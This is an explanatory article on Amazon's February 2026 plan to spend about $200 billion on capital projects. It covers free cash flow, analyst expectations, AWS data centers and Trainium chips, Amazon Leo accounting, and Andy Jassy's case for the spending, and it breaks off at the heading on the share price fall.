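# Amazon's $200 billion capital spending plan for 2026 and the fall in its shares

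## What did Amazon announce on February 5, 2026?

Amazon is an American online retailer and marketplace that also rents out cloud computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS). On February 5, 2026, it said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on data centers, chips, robots, satellites and other long-lived assets. It had spent roughly $130 billion in 2025, and most published forecasts for 2026 were near $150 billion. Its shares fell sharply on the evening of the announcement. In July, Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive (Fortune, 2026).

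Amazon (2026) published the original figure in its fourth-quarter 2025 results release, in one sentence of a statement from chief executive Andy Jassy. He said that Amazon expected to invest "about $200 billion in capital expenditures across Amazon in 2026" because of strong demand for its existing offerings and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites. He anticipated a strong long-term return on invested capital (annual after-tax operating profit divided by the capital that produces it).

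The release also includes formal guidance (a company's public forecast of its own results or spending), but only for first-quarter sales and operating income. Analysts and reporters still treated the $200 billion as guidance, although the release gave no range, timetable or split between businesses for it. Amazon gave limited detail on its call with analysts that afternoon.

Amazon reports its results in three segments. North America and International, which include its stores and related businesses such as advertising and Prime subscriptions, had 2025 sales of $426.3 billion and $161.9 billion. AWS, which rents out computing, storage and AI services, had sales of $128.7 billion. AWS accounted for 18% of the company's sales but 57% of its operating income, or $45.6 billion of $80.0 billion. Reuters' *Amazon sees 50% boost to capital spending this year, shares tumble* put AWS's share of operating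 income at over 60%, which is a little high for 2025. AWS earned about 35 cents of operating income per dollar of sales, compared with 7 cents in North America and 3 cents in International.

### How Amazon counts its spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. A company subtracts the cost from its profit over the asset's useful life, through a yearly charge called depreciation, rather than all at once when it pays. It can therefore report healthy profits while its cash falls, so judging a spending plan of this size requires looking at cash flow as well as profit.

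Amazon's operating cash flow, the cash its operations bring in before capital spending, rose 20% to $139.5 billion in 2025. Its net income was much lower, at $77.7 billion, mostly because net income is calculated after subtracting $65.8 billion of depreciation and similar non-cash charges.

Amazon then subtracts its own measure of capital spending, cash capex: purchases of property and equipment, minus proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. What remains is free cash flow. For 2025:

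$139.5 billion (operating cash flow) − $128.3 billion (cash capex) = $11.2 billion (free cash flow)

A year earlier, free cash flow had been $38.2 billion. Amazon publishes these figures each quarter for the trailing twelve months, the sum of the latest four quarters. On that basis, free cash flow was $47.7 billion in September 2024 and fell in each of the next five quarters. It fell because cash capex grew by about $63 billion over that period, while operating cash flow grew by about $27 billion.

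Amazon's operating cash flow would have to grow 43% in 2026 to match the $200 billion in planned capital spending. Reuters reported on the evening of the release that Asit Sharma, an analyst at the investment firm The Motley Fool, expected it to fall short. A shortfall would make free cash flow negative.

Press reports give different figures for Amazon's 2025 spending because some use the gross figure and others the net one. Gross purchases of property and equipment were $131.8 billion. Subtracting the $3.5 billion Amazon received from property and equipment sales and incentives leaves $128.3 billion in cash capex. MSNBC's *Amazon stock falls 8% on $200 billion spending forecast, earnings miss* and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s stock falls after it ups its 2026 capital spending forecast* (2026) used the gross figure, rounded down to $131 billion, while an Associated Press story carried by Newsday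 used the net figure. The planned increase is 52% from the gross figure and 56% from the net one, which reporters rounded to anything from "more than 50%" to "nearly 60%". GeekWire instead compared the plan with $125 billion, Amazon's earlier estimate for 2025.

The choice matters more for free cash flow, because little cash is left after the purchases are subtracted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon’s $200 Billion AI Spending Shocker Has Wall Street Asking One Question* (2026) subtracted gross purchases and got $7.7 billion for 2025, which is almost a third below Amazon's own figure of $11.2 billion, though both are correct.

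Amazon did not specify in the release which measure the $200 billion is based on. Its free cash flow calculation uses the net measure, so 56% is probably the better comparison, though the $3.5 billion difference between the two measures could easily fall within the rounding of "about $200 billion".

Both measures count only cash that Amazon has already paid out. The $131.8 billion for 2025 therefore excludes a $10.2 billion increase in unpaid bills for property and equipment, as well as $2.9 billion of such assets acquired under finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. At the end of 2025 Amazon valued all its property and equipment, after depreciation, at $357.0 billion, up from $252.7 billion a year earlier. The $200 billion it planned to spend in 2026 was more than half of that year-end value.

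### What analysts had expected

The consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts. Several data firms compile one, each from its own pool of analysts, so the figure that Amazon exceeded varies by firm.

The most widely repeated figure, $146.6 billion, comes from FactSet, as MSNBC noted; the Associated Press rounded it to $147 billion. Durán, in *Amazon shares plunge after showing USD200b capex plan for 2026*, used a slightly lower average from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's data business. Otto (2026), in *Alphabet and Amazon earnings previews*, published a slightly higher one from Visible Alpha, part of S&P Global, two days before the release. Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) and CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* each gave a round number without saying who compiled it.

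| Compiler | Expected 2026 capex | Amount by which $200 billion exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| LSEG (Durán) | $144.7 billion | $55.3 billion (38%) |
| FactSet (MSNBC) | $146.6 billion | $53.4 billion (36%) |
| Visible Alpha (Otto) | $148.1 billion | $51.9 billion (35%) |
| Not named (Bloomberg) | about $150 billion | about $50 billion (33%) |
| Not named (CRN) | $160 billion | $40 billion (25%) |

A gap of $44 billion also circulated, which would imply a consensus of roughly $156 billion, but that matches none of the three averages with a known compiler. Those three are within $3.5 billion of one another, so it is safest to say that Amazon's plan exceeded expectations by $52 billion to $55 billion, or a bit more than a third. The higher consensus figures may come from analysts who raised their forecasts after Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced its own very large plan on February 4,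 but this is a guess.

Amazon's capex grew in 2025 by 59% on the gross measure and 65% on the net one. The three averages of analysts' forecasts implied that growth would slow to between 10% and 15% in 2026, but Amazon said it planned another year of growth nearly as steep as the last.

### The rest of the release

Apart from the $200 billion spending plan, Amazon's results were good but fairly ordinary. Quarterly revenue rose 14% to $213.4 billion (12% excluding exchange-rate changes), above the analyst consensus of $211.3 billion. AWS revenue grew 24% to $35.6 billion, its fastest growth in 13 quarters. Analysts had expected about 21%, according to CRN.

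Earnings were $1.95 a share, against a consensus of $1.97 given by SiliconANGLE, and many headlines that evening accurately called this a miss. Operating income rose to $25.0 billion from $21.2 billion a year earlier, after about $2.4 billion of special charges: $1.1 billion for Italian tax disputes and a lawsuit, $730 million for severance and $610 million for write-downs, mainly of physical stores. Those charges come to roughly 22 cents a share before tax, so a two-cent shortfall is weak evidence of trouble in the businesses themselves, though some analysts may have allowed for part of the charges in advance. *Amazon Delivers on AWS, but $200 bln Cap-Ex Plan Clouds the Outlook* (2026), a note on the market commentary site Briefing.com, pointed out that operating income without the charges would have been $27.4 billion, above Amazon's forecast of $21 billion to $26 billion for the quarter.

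The guidance for the first quarter of 2026 was a bigger disappointment. Amazon forecast sales of $173.5 billion to $178.5 billion, in line with expectations, and operating income of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion. Even the top of the operating income range was below the LSEG consensus of $22.04 billion. Operating income in the same quarter of 2025 had been $18.4 billion. Amazon said the forecast included about $1 billion of additional costs for Amazon Leo, its low-orbit satellite internet network, as well as spending on very fast delivery and lower prices in its stores abroad.

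By February 25, analysts had responded by raising their forecasts of first-quarter revenue by 1% and cutting those of operating profit by 6.7%, according to Visible Alpha data in Otto (2026), *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook*. They cut their forecast of operating profit for the whole of 2026 by only 2.4%. A jump in capital spending would have little effect on profits at first, because depreciation spreads the expense over years.

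### The plans of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon was the last of the four largest spenders on AI data centers to report that season, and its spending plan was the biggest. Alphabet had forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. The available figure for Microsoft is its recent pace of spending, not a plan. It spent $37.5 billion in its latest quarter, up 66% from a year before, and Particle.news' *Big Tech Maps $650–$700 Billion AI Spend for 2026* estimated roughly $145 billion for the year. With Amazon's $200 billion, the total is between $635 billion and $665 billion. That fits the total of more than $630 billion that Reuters reported, but the top of the range in the Particle.news headline looks high.

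Alphabet's plan had exceeded analysts' forecasts by more than Amazon's did. On February 3, the Visible Alpha consensus for Alphabet's 2026 capital spending was $120.8 billion. The midpoint of Alphabet's range, $180 billion, was 49% above that, while Amazon's plan was 35% above its own Visible Alpha consensus. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), an Associated Press report on Amazon's own increase eight days later.

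GeekWire cautioned that Amazon's total isn't strictly comparable with the others because it also includes the warehouses and delivery network behind its stores. Jassy told analysts that the money would go predominantly to AWS, but he didn't give its exact share. The ranking depends on that share. If a tenth of the $200 billion went to warehouses, robots and satellites, the remaining $180 billion would equal the midpoint of Alphabet's February range.

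## What was the $200 billion to be spent on?

Amazon did not publish a dollar breakdown of the $200 billion, but AWS was the main recipient. According to Bloomberg, Jassy said most of the AWS money was for AI workloads. GeekWire quoted him as saying that some was also for "core" workloads, the ordinary computing and storage that customers rent for purposes other than AI.

Amazon's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives a rough idea of how the spending is split between segments. It lists each segment's net additions to property and equipment. These add up to more than Amazon's cash capital spending, mainly because they include assets that it has received but not yet paid for.

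| Net additions to property and equipment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $24.8 billion | $53.3 billion | $96.5 billion |
| North America | $17.5 billion | $24.3 billion | $35.9 billion |
| International | $4.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Corporate | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total | $48.3 billion | $85.8 billion | $142.4 billion |
| AWS share | 51% | 62% | 68% |

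If AWS kept its 68% share in 2026, it would get about $136 billion of the $200 billion. If the rest of the company matched its 2025 total of about $46 billion, AWS would get about $154 billion. Both estimates are rough, but both are well below $180 billion, the midpoint of Alphabet's February range. Jassy said "most" of the AWS money was for AI. That means more than half, which implies at least $70 billion or so, and possibly much more.

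Data centers probably account for a slightly larger share of the spending than AWS does. Amazon assigns its servers and networking equipment to the segments that use them, so the machines that run its online stores count toward the North America and International segments.

The emphasis was still on AI in the autumn. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) described the enlarged $220 billion plan as largely for AI data centers. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) attributed the past year's increase in property and equipment purchases mainly to AI.

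### The parts of an AI data center

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy said AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear before it can bill customers.

Amazon owns about half of the floor space that AWS uses (28.5 million of 56.8 million square feet), but only about 6% of the space used by its two store segments. This affects how much of the cost appears in capex, because rent on an ordinary lease is an operating cost. Servers that Amazon buys are capex even if it installs them in a rented building. In 2025, Amazon took on $19.9 billion of assets under such operating leases, in addition to its capital spending.

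Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He said that renting instead from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in hosting AI chips, would leave a cloud provider with an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than leasing a data center long-term. That is his own figure, and he was arguing for Amazon's approach, but it explains why so much of the company's AI spending is capex.

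Capital spending on power includes grid connections, transformers and backup generators. The electricity itself is a running cost, although Amazon commits to buying some of it many years ahead. At the end of 2025 it had contracts for about 200 million megawatt-hours, with an average of 16 years left to run. Spread evenly over 16 years, that would be about 1.4 gigawatts of continuous power (a large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt). The contract total covers only those that Amazon has to account for as financial derivatives, so its full commitments may be larger.

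Chips called accelerators do most of the computing in an AI data center, carrying out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and Nvidia is the main supplier. A server combines several accelerators with ordinary processors and memory, and networking equipment links thousands of servers so they can work together on one AI model. This equipment lasts five or six years, while the building lasts more than 30.

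Amazon said in its first-quarter 2026 report that it had taken delivery of more than 2.1 million AI chips in the previous 12 months, more than half of them its own Trainium chips. It also planned to deploy over a million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year.

That is only about 7% more than the earlier figure, while planned capital spending for 2026 was more than 50% above the 2025 total. Both chip counts are rounded, and Amazon may install a chip months after it arrives. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the extra money was going to more expensive chips and memory, and to buildings and power, rather than to many more chips.

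### How much power AWS is adding

Cloud companies often measure their AI capacity in gigawatts of power, because a data center can run only as many chips as it has electricity for. Counting chips is less useful because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one.

AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, according to Jassy's letter. In October 2025, Amazon had reported adding 3.8 gigawatts over the preceding 12 months. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* quotes Jassy as saying that month that AWS had twice the power capacity it had in 2022 and was on track to double it again by 2027.

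Jassy did not give a total in either statement, but the two together imply a minimum. If capacity doubled between 2022 and October 2025, AWS added as much in that period as it had in 2022. It added 3.8 gigawatts in the final year alone, so it must have had at least 3.8 gigawatts in 2022 and at least 7.6 gigawatts by October 2025.

To double again, AWS would therefore have to add at least 7.6 gigawatts in about 26 months, or 3.5 gigawatts a year. It would almost certainly need to add more, because it also added capacity in 2023 and 2024. If it added even half a gigawatt over those two years, it would have to build faster than it did in 2025 to meet the target.

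### Trainium and Project Rainier

Trainium is Amazon's own accelerator. AWS customers use it to train AI models and to run them (inference). Amazon described three generations of the chip in its February release, and Jassy added details in April.

| Chip | Availability | Amazon's stated performance | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 1.4 million delivered by February 2026 | About 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs | Largely sold out |
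| Trainium3 | Shipping since early 2026 | 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2 | Nearly all committed by April |
| Trainium4 | First deliveries due in 2027 | 6 times the computing performance of Trainium3 on very short (4-bit) numbers, and 4 times the memory bandwidth | A significant part reserved by April |

Price-performance is the amount of computing a customer gets per dollar. A 30% improvement means the same work costs about 23% less, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. Jassy did not name the GPUs or workloads behind his comparison, so it is hard to check. Multiplying the gains for Trainium2 and Trainium3 would not give Trainium3's advantage over Nvidia's current products, because Nvidia's chips have improved too.

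The largest installation of Trainium2 chips is Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Amazon launched it in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips. By February it had more than 500,000, over a third of all the Trainium2 chips delivered by then, and Amazon called it the world's largest operational AI computing cluster. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, but it reports those investments separately from capex, so they are not part of the $200 billion.

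In his letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium, "at scale", would save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capex a year. The price of a GPU includes the seller's profit and a contribution to its design costs, which Amazon avoids paying when it orders its own Trainium chips from a manufacturer. Amazon still has to pay its own designers, but mostly as a research expense rather than capex, so its overall saving is smaller than the saving in capex.

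The saving is relative to what Amazon would spend if it used other companies' chips for the same work. The $200 billion plan presumably already accounts for Amazon's use of Trainium, so the saving does not lower that figure.

Another figure in the letter allows a rough check of the claim. Jassy estimated that if Amazon's chip business sold its 2026 output to AWS and outside customers, as other chip companies do, its annual revenue would be about $50 billion. The chips would therefore cost AWS roughly $50 billion at market prices. To save $20 billion a year, Amazon would have to produce them for $30 billion or less, which is at least 40% below the market price. This seems plausible given how profitable Nvidia is. But the $50 billion is Amazon's own estimate, and it also covers Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, a networking chip.

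Actual revenue from Amazon's chips is lower, because Amazon so far rents out their computing power instead of selling the chips. In February, Amazon said Trainium and Graviton had a combined run rate (the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four) of over $10 billion. By April the figure was over $20 billion, but it also included Nitro, so the business did not necessarily double in a quarter.

Demand for Trainium kept growing during 2026. Amazon said in its first-quarter release that OpenAI had committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts. Together that is up to about 7 gigawatts, nearly twice what AWS added in 2025. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the October call, reported that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year.

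According to the same account, customers saved over $2 billion in the third quarter by using those two chips. This suggests that the chips are cheaper to use, but doesn't show how much Amazon saves on capex. Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. Chips it sells outright would count as inventory, so the cost of making them would not be included in capital spending.

### Warehouses and robots

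Amazon's two store segments accounted for $43.5 billion of net additions to property and equipment in 2025, including their share of the company's servers. Amazon leases most of its warehouses, so much of the rest is likely to be spending on the equipment inside them.

A growing part of that equipment is robotic. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and now has over a million robots in its warehouses, which help store, pick, sort and move goods. Jassy argues that they speed up delivery, lower the cost of carrying a wide range of products, and take over movements that injure workers. He did not say how much of the $200 billion would go to robotics.

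Amazon is also adding new kinds of warehouse to shorten delivery times. It has built more than 85 same-day centers in the US, which stock its 90,000 most popular products, and in India it has more than 360 very small warehouses for deliveries within 20 minutes. It has committed more than $4 billion over several years to expanding its rural delivery network in the US. Even if Amazon spent all of that in 2026, it would be about 2% of the $200 billion.

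### Amazon Leo and its accounting

Amazon Leo will compete with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Amazon had more than 200 satellites in orbit in April 2026 and nearly 400 by the end of July, according to *Amazon Leo nears 400 satellites, initial service to begin this year* (Chen, 2026).

Amazon started launching Leo satellites well before it had a service to sell, which has an unusual effect on its accounts. It pays rocket companies deposits for future launches and records them as assets. Under the policy in its annual report for 2025, it expenses each deposit when the launch takes place, so the full cost reduces profit immediately. Once the service is commercially viable, which includes having sales to customers, Amazon will move the remaining deposits into property and equipment. It will then treat the cost of later launches as capex and depreciate it.

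Suppose, for illustration, that a launch costs $100 million and the satellites last five years. Before the change, Amazon's operating income falls by $100 million in the quarter of the launch. After the change, it falls by $20 million a year for five years.

Amazon pays the same amount of cash in both cases. Before the change, the payment reduces operating cash flow. Afterwards it counts as capex, so operating cash flow and capex are both $100 million higher than they would have been, and free cash flow, the difference between them, does not change. But moving deposits that Amazon paid before the change to property and equipment adds nothing to cash capex, because it involves no new payment.

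Capitalizing Leo's costs matters more for Amazon's profit than for its spending plan. The company's first-quarter forecast included $1 billion of additional Leo costs, equal to about 5% of expected operating income at the midpoint of its range, but only 2% of an average quarter's capital spending under a $200 billion plan. The change could therefore noticeably improve reported profit without any improvement in the underlying business.

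Amazon expected to start capitalizing the costs when commercial service began in the fourth quarter of 2026. Jassy's April letter had given mid-2026 as the official launch date, but by late July he expected initial service before the end of the year. That was still the plan in October, according to *Amazon Leo Aiming to Sway Consumers From Starlink With Prime, Other Bundles* (Neenan, 2026). Because of the delay, Amazon had to expense more of its 2026 launches, which lowered its profit for the year and slightly lowered its capex.

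Two announcements in December extended the program well beyond 2026. Amazon (2026) said it was investing nearly $2 billion in Washington state, in a satellite factory at the Port of Seattle and a research campus in Bellevue. A day later, Amazon (2026) announced a contract for 120 launches with Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's executive chair, Jeff Bezos. Amazon had already booked more than 100 launches with several companies. The new launches are to carry more than 5,000 satellites, but the first is due in 2029, so the contract probably accounts for little, if any, of Amazon's 2026 spending.

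## Why did Andy Jassy say the spending would pay?

Jassy argued that AWS could rent out new capacity as soon as it was running, and that the capacity would keep earning money for years after it had paid back its cost. Building faster would therefore lower free cash flow at first and raise it later. He made this case on the February 5 call and at greater length in his April letter to shareholders, then added figures on the July and October calls.

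### More demand than capacity

Jassy began with a shortage of computing capacity. In the April letter, which Amazon published on its website, he wrote that AWS could be growing even faster than 24% if it had more capacity. Two large customers had asked to rent everything AWS could offer in 2026 on its Graviton processors, and AWS refused because other customers needed them too. Graviton is a general-purpose processor rather than an AI accelerator, so these requests are mainly evidence of demand for ordinary computing. But AI adds to that demand. According to a transcript of the July call from VectorShift (2026), Jassy said that AI agents' use of software tools and some of the later stages of training a model run mostly on general-purpose processors.

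Jassy expected AWS to remain short of capacity. *Amazon 2Q26* (techstock01, 2026) quotes him as saying in July that the shortage would continue for the rest of 2026 and probably in 2027, and that the demand AWS already had for 2028 was "striking".

But much of the demand in Jassy's long-term case had yet to appear. On the February call, CRN reported, he compared the AI market to a barbell. One end is AI labs, which buy huge amounts of computing. The other is companies that already save money by using AI for jobs such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle consists of large companies' main business applications, for which they were still evaluating AI, and new businesses built around AI. He thought the middle might become the largest and most durable part of the market, but said most of its demand was still to come. A shortage in 2026 is therefore good evidence that AWS can find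 customers for what it builds now, but weaker evidence that it will grow as much as he expects.

Jassy also said that AWS was earning revenue from new capacity as fast as it installed it, and that it had years of experience in forecasting demand without leaving much capacity idle. The shortage only partly fits the second claim. If AWS's recent forecasts were wrong, they were too low, which is the cheaper mistake for a company that owns expensive equipment. But the shortage doesn't show how well AWS would foresee a fall in demand.

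Jassy expected Amazon's own Trainium chips to raise the return further. Apart from saving capex, they would improve the operating margin on inference by "several hundred basis points" compared with other companies' chips. That means AWS would keep at least a few dollars more of every $100 in inference revenue. He also wanted cheaper chips to lower the price of AI so that customers would use more of it. Any saving AWS passes on to customers has to pay off through higher volume instead of a higher margin.

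Jassy also wrote that customers who expand their use of AI buy more storage, databases and ordinary computing from AWS. If so, the AI equipment brings in more than the revenue from AI services, but it's hard to tell from the outside how much more.

He also wrote that Amazon was not investing $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a "substantial portion" of the AWS part. Much of that capacity would start earning revenue only in 2027 and 2028. He did not say what percentage was committed, and named only one commitment, from OpenAI, worth over $100 billion. Contracts like this make it less likely that a data center will stand empty, as long as the customer can pay.

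### A rare chance, and the risk of overbuilding

These reasons could justify a large investment but not necessarily several years of weak free cash flow. Jassy defended the weak cash flow by arguing that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and had over 900 million weekly users by April. OpenAI and Anthropic each reportedly had a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion. He wrote that electricity took 40 years to spread and that AI seemed to be moving ten times faster.

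Fast adoption supports Jassy's forecast of demand much more strongly than his forecast of returns, which depend on what AWS can charge and how much competitors build. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Amazon "has to invest at these levels just to stay in the race", which could be true even if the returns were poor. If every large cloud company reasons this way, together they may build more than customers want at current prices.

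Jassy accepted some risk of building too much. He wrote in the letter that a company pursuing a big change might invest "a little more than needed", and that this was better than missing much of the benefit. The trade-off is reasonable when demand is growing quickly, because customers soon use the extra capacity. But overspending by even a tenth of the $200 billion would cost $20 billion, a quarter of Amazon's operating income in 2025.

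By October, Jassy was forecasting that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years, according to 鲍. AWS then had a run rate of $184 billion. Two years of 40% growth would take it to about $361 billion. It would then have to grow by roughly 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in year five, or by about 14% a year to reach it in year ten.

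### Analysts asked for a limit

On the February call, analysts Mark Mahaney and Doug Anmuth asked about a floor on free cash flow or other limits on the spending. Neither Jassy nor chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky gave one. Jassy said the plan wasn't "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", meaning a pursuit of revenue at the expense of profit. He was confident of a strong return on invested capital, and said Amazon had already achieved one with its core AWS business.

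Jassy had good reason to avoid promising a floor for free cash flow. Operating cash flow was unlikely to grow fast enough to cover the plan, so a promise of positive free cash flow would probably have forced Amazon to cut the spending it had just announced. A promise of a strong long-term return has no date or number attached, so investors can't tell in any given year whether Amazon has missed it.

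In July, Jassy came closest to describing a limit on the spending. He said AWS usually buys servers and networking equipment a few months before using them, when it has a good view of demand: "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." This lets Amazon slow its spending on equipment, but not on data centers to the same extent. It starts paying for a data center about two years before the first server goes in, and may have spent most of that money by the time demand weakens.

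The investor Tunguz (2026) contrasted this with Microsoft, whose finance chief, Amy Hood, had said she could throttle spending on short-lived equipment. "Microsoft hedges. Amazon does not," he concluded. That seems too strong, since Jassy claimed much the same flexibility over servers. But Amazon did choose to spend more, and it had just raised its plan for the year. Its cash capex in the second quarter was $53.1 billion, while Microsoft's was $35.8 billion, or nearly $41 billion with finance leases.

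In October, Jassy said Amazon could fund the program. The company expected capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027.

### Why cash falls before it rises

In his April letter, Jassy explained how a profitable investment can reduce free cash flow. AWS typically pays for new capacity 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers for it. It then earns the money back over the life of the assets, which is five or six years for equipment and 30 or more for buildings. While AWS is growing quickly, each new batch of capacity it pays for is larger than the ones already earning money.

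He added in July that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to break even, and that customers were signing up for most new AI capacity for at least five years. Each set of servers would therefore produce surplus cash for two or three years, after which AWS could install new ones in the same building. Jassy expected five or six generations of servers per data center, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026), and every generation after the first should be more profitable because AWS has already paid for the building. This assumes that a data center built in 2026 will still suit the servers of the 2040s.

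This example uses invented numbers and leaves out buildings, tax and interest. A cloud company buys servers at the end of each year, spending $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $30 billion in every year after that. It depreciates each purchase evenly over five years. Every $100 of servers brings in $50 of revenue a year for the next five years and costs $15 a year to run, which leaves $35 a year in cash. The servers break even after 2.9 years, close to Jassy's average, and return $175 in total.

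| Year | Spending on servers | Cash from earlier servers | Free cash flow | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion | $0 |
| 2 | $20 billion | $3.5 billion | −$16.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $10.5 billion | −$19.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 4 | $30 billion | $21 billion | −$9 billion | $9 billion |
| 5 | $30 billion | $31.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
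| 6 | $30 billion | $42 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 7 | $30 billion | $49 billion | $19 billion | $21 billion |
| 8 | $30 billion | $52.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion |

Every purchase in the table is equally good, yet free cash flow gets worse for three years while profit rises. Free cash flow recovers once spending stops growing, and equals profit by the eighth year. The company has to get $55 billion from elsewhere to cover the gap, and doesn't recover all of it until the end of year 8. Adding data centers would increase the early cash losses, because the company would have to pay for them even earlier.

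The recovery depends on slower growth in spending. Each purchase in the example earns a return of about 22% a year (the interest rate at which a $100 deposit would cover five yearly withdrawals of $35). If the company increased its spending by more than that every year, its free cash flow would never become positive. Amazon's plan for 2026, after the July increase, was 71% above its 2025 cash capex. Amazon also has cash coming in from its stores, advertising and older AWS capacity, so its threshold is different, but it too needs spending to slow relative to revenue. Jassy said this "will happen at some point" but did not say when.

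Amazon's free cash flow has recovered quickly before. Chang (2026) pointed out in *AI's payback math* that it turned negative over the trailing twelve months in mid-2026 for the first time since 2023. It had become strongly positive in between. These figures cover the whole company, so they are weak evidence about how quickly AWS's AI spending will pay off.

### When the argument fails

The example assumes that a server earns as much in its fifth year as in its first. That's optimistic if better chips keep arriving, because customers will pay less for the old ones. Suppose each new purchase still brings in $50 of revenue per $100 spent in its first year, but the revenue then falls by a fixed percentage every year while running costs stay the same.

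| Yearly fall in revenue from a server | Cash returned over five years per $100 spent |
|---|---|
| None | $175 |
| 10% | $130 |
| 18% | $100 |
| 25% | $78 |

At 18% a year, the servers only just return their cost. If the company's spending again levels off at $30 billion a year, free cash flow climbs back to roughly zero and stays there, because the servers bring in about as much as the company spends. It never recovers the cash it put in at the start.

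The good and bad cases look much alike in the early years. In year 3, free cash flow is −$20.4 billion with falling prices and −$19.5 billion with steady ones, while operating profit is $3.6 billion and $4.5 billion respectively. The gap becomes obvious only in about year 5, and by then the company has spent $120 billion. Amazon's trailing free cash flow, which D'Innocenzio reported as −$42.4 billion in September 2026, is what one would expect in the build-up phase of either case.

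An 18% yearly decline is plausible. Amazon's price-performance figures imply that Trainium3 does the same work for 23% to 29% less than Trainium2. If AWS made an improvement of that size every two years, and the price of older chips fell to match, those chips would bring in about 12% to 15% less revenue each year. If a new generation came every year, the yearly drop would be the full 23% to 29%. A shortage slows this decline, since customers who can't get new chips will keep paying for old ones. That's one reason Jassy's case depends so much on demand exceeding supply through 2027 and beyond.

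Idle servers reduce returns, as lower prices do. If the company in the example could rent out only 70% of its capacity, and its running costs didn't fall, every $100 of servers would again return just $100. With steady prices, cutting a server's working life from five years to four would also lower the yearly return from about 22% to 15%, and cutting it to three would lower the return to 2.5%.

Five-year contracts are probably the strongest part of Jassy's argument, because they protect AWS against all three problems if they fix the price and the customer keeps paying. Once a contract ends, AWS has to find a use for five-year-old servers, so earnings in a sixth year are much less certain.

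### The comparison with early AWS

Jassy's main evidence that Amazon's free cash flow would recover was that it had done so before. In the early years of cloud computing, AWS's capital spending rose as it grew, which held down the company's free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, he wrote, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" By 2025, AWS earned most of Amazon's operating income.

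Much of that experience carries over. AWS still pays for capacity before it can bill for it, and still spreads the cost of its buildings and networks over many customers. It has found ways to make servers last longer and break even sooner. It also has customers whose data and applications are already in its data centers, and Jassy argues that they'll want to run AI nearby to avoid delays. Amazon is better prepared in one respect, because it has had its own AI chip since early in this build-out. In the first, it relied on Intel's processors until it introduced Graviton in 2018, well into the build-out.

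In the letter, Jassy also compares AWS's early revenue with its revenue from AI. Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had a revenue run rate of $58 million. Three years into what Jassy calls the AI wave, its run rate from AI was over $15 billion, nearly 260 times as much. The comparison is less useful than it looks because AWS had to find its first customers from scratch, while its AI services went on sale to the existing customers of a very large cloud business. It also leaves out costs. AWS spends far more now than it did then, so higher revenue doesn't show that the return will be as good.

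A mistake would also do more damage at this scale. Amazon could have closed AWS without much harm when its run rate was $58 million, but the $200 billion planned for 2026 was well above all the cash Amazon's operations brought in during 2025.

Competition may be the most important difference. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are building on a similar scale, and the first two sell cloud computing to the same customers. The mix of customers is also different. AWS first grew by serving many start-ups, such as Dropbox and Pinterest, and then added large companies and governments. In early 2026, AI demand came largely from a few labs that buy in enormous quantities and so can bargain harder over price than a start-up could.

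Early AWS is a single case, and Jassy chose it because it worked. He wrote in the same letter that some of Amazon's grocery experiments had not. The history of AWS shows that a good investment can reduce Amazon's free cash flow for years, so weak cash flow doesn't prove that an investment is bad. But investors can't infer from that history how much customers will pay in 2030 for AI servers that AWS bought in 2026.

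## How far did the shares fall?

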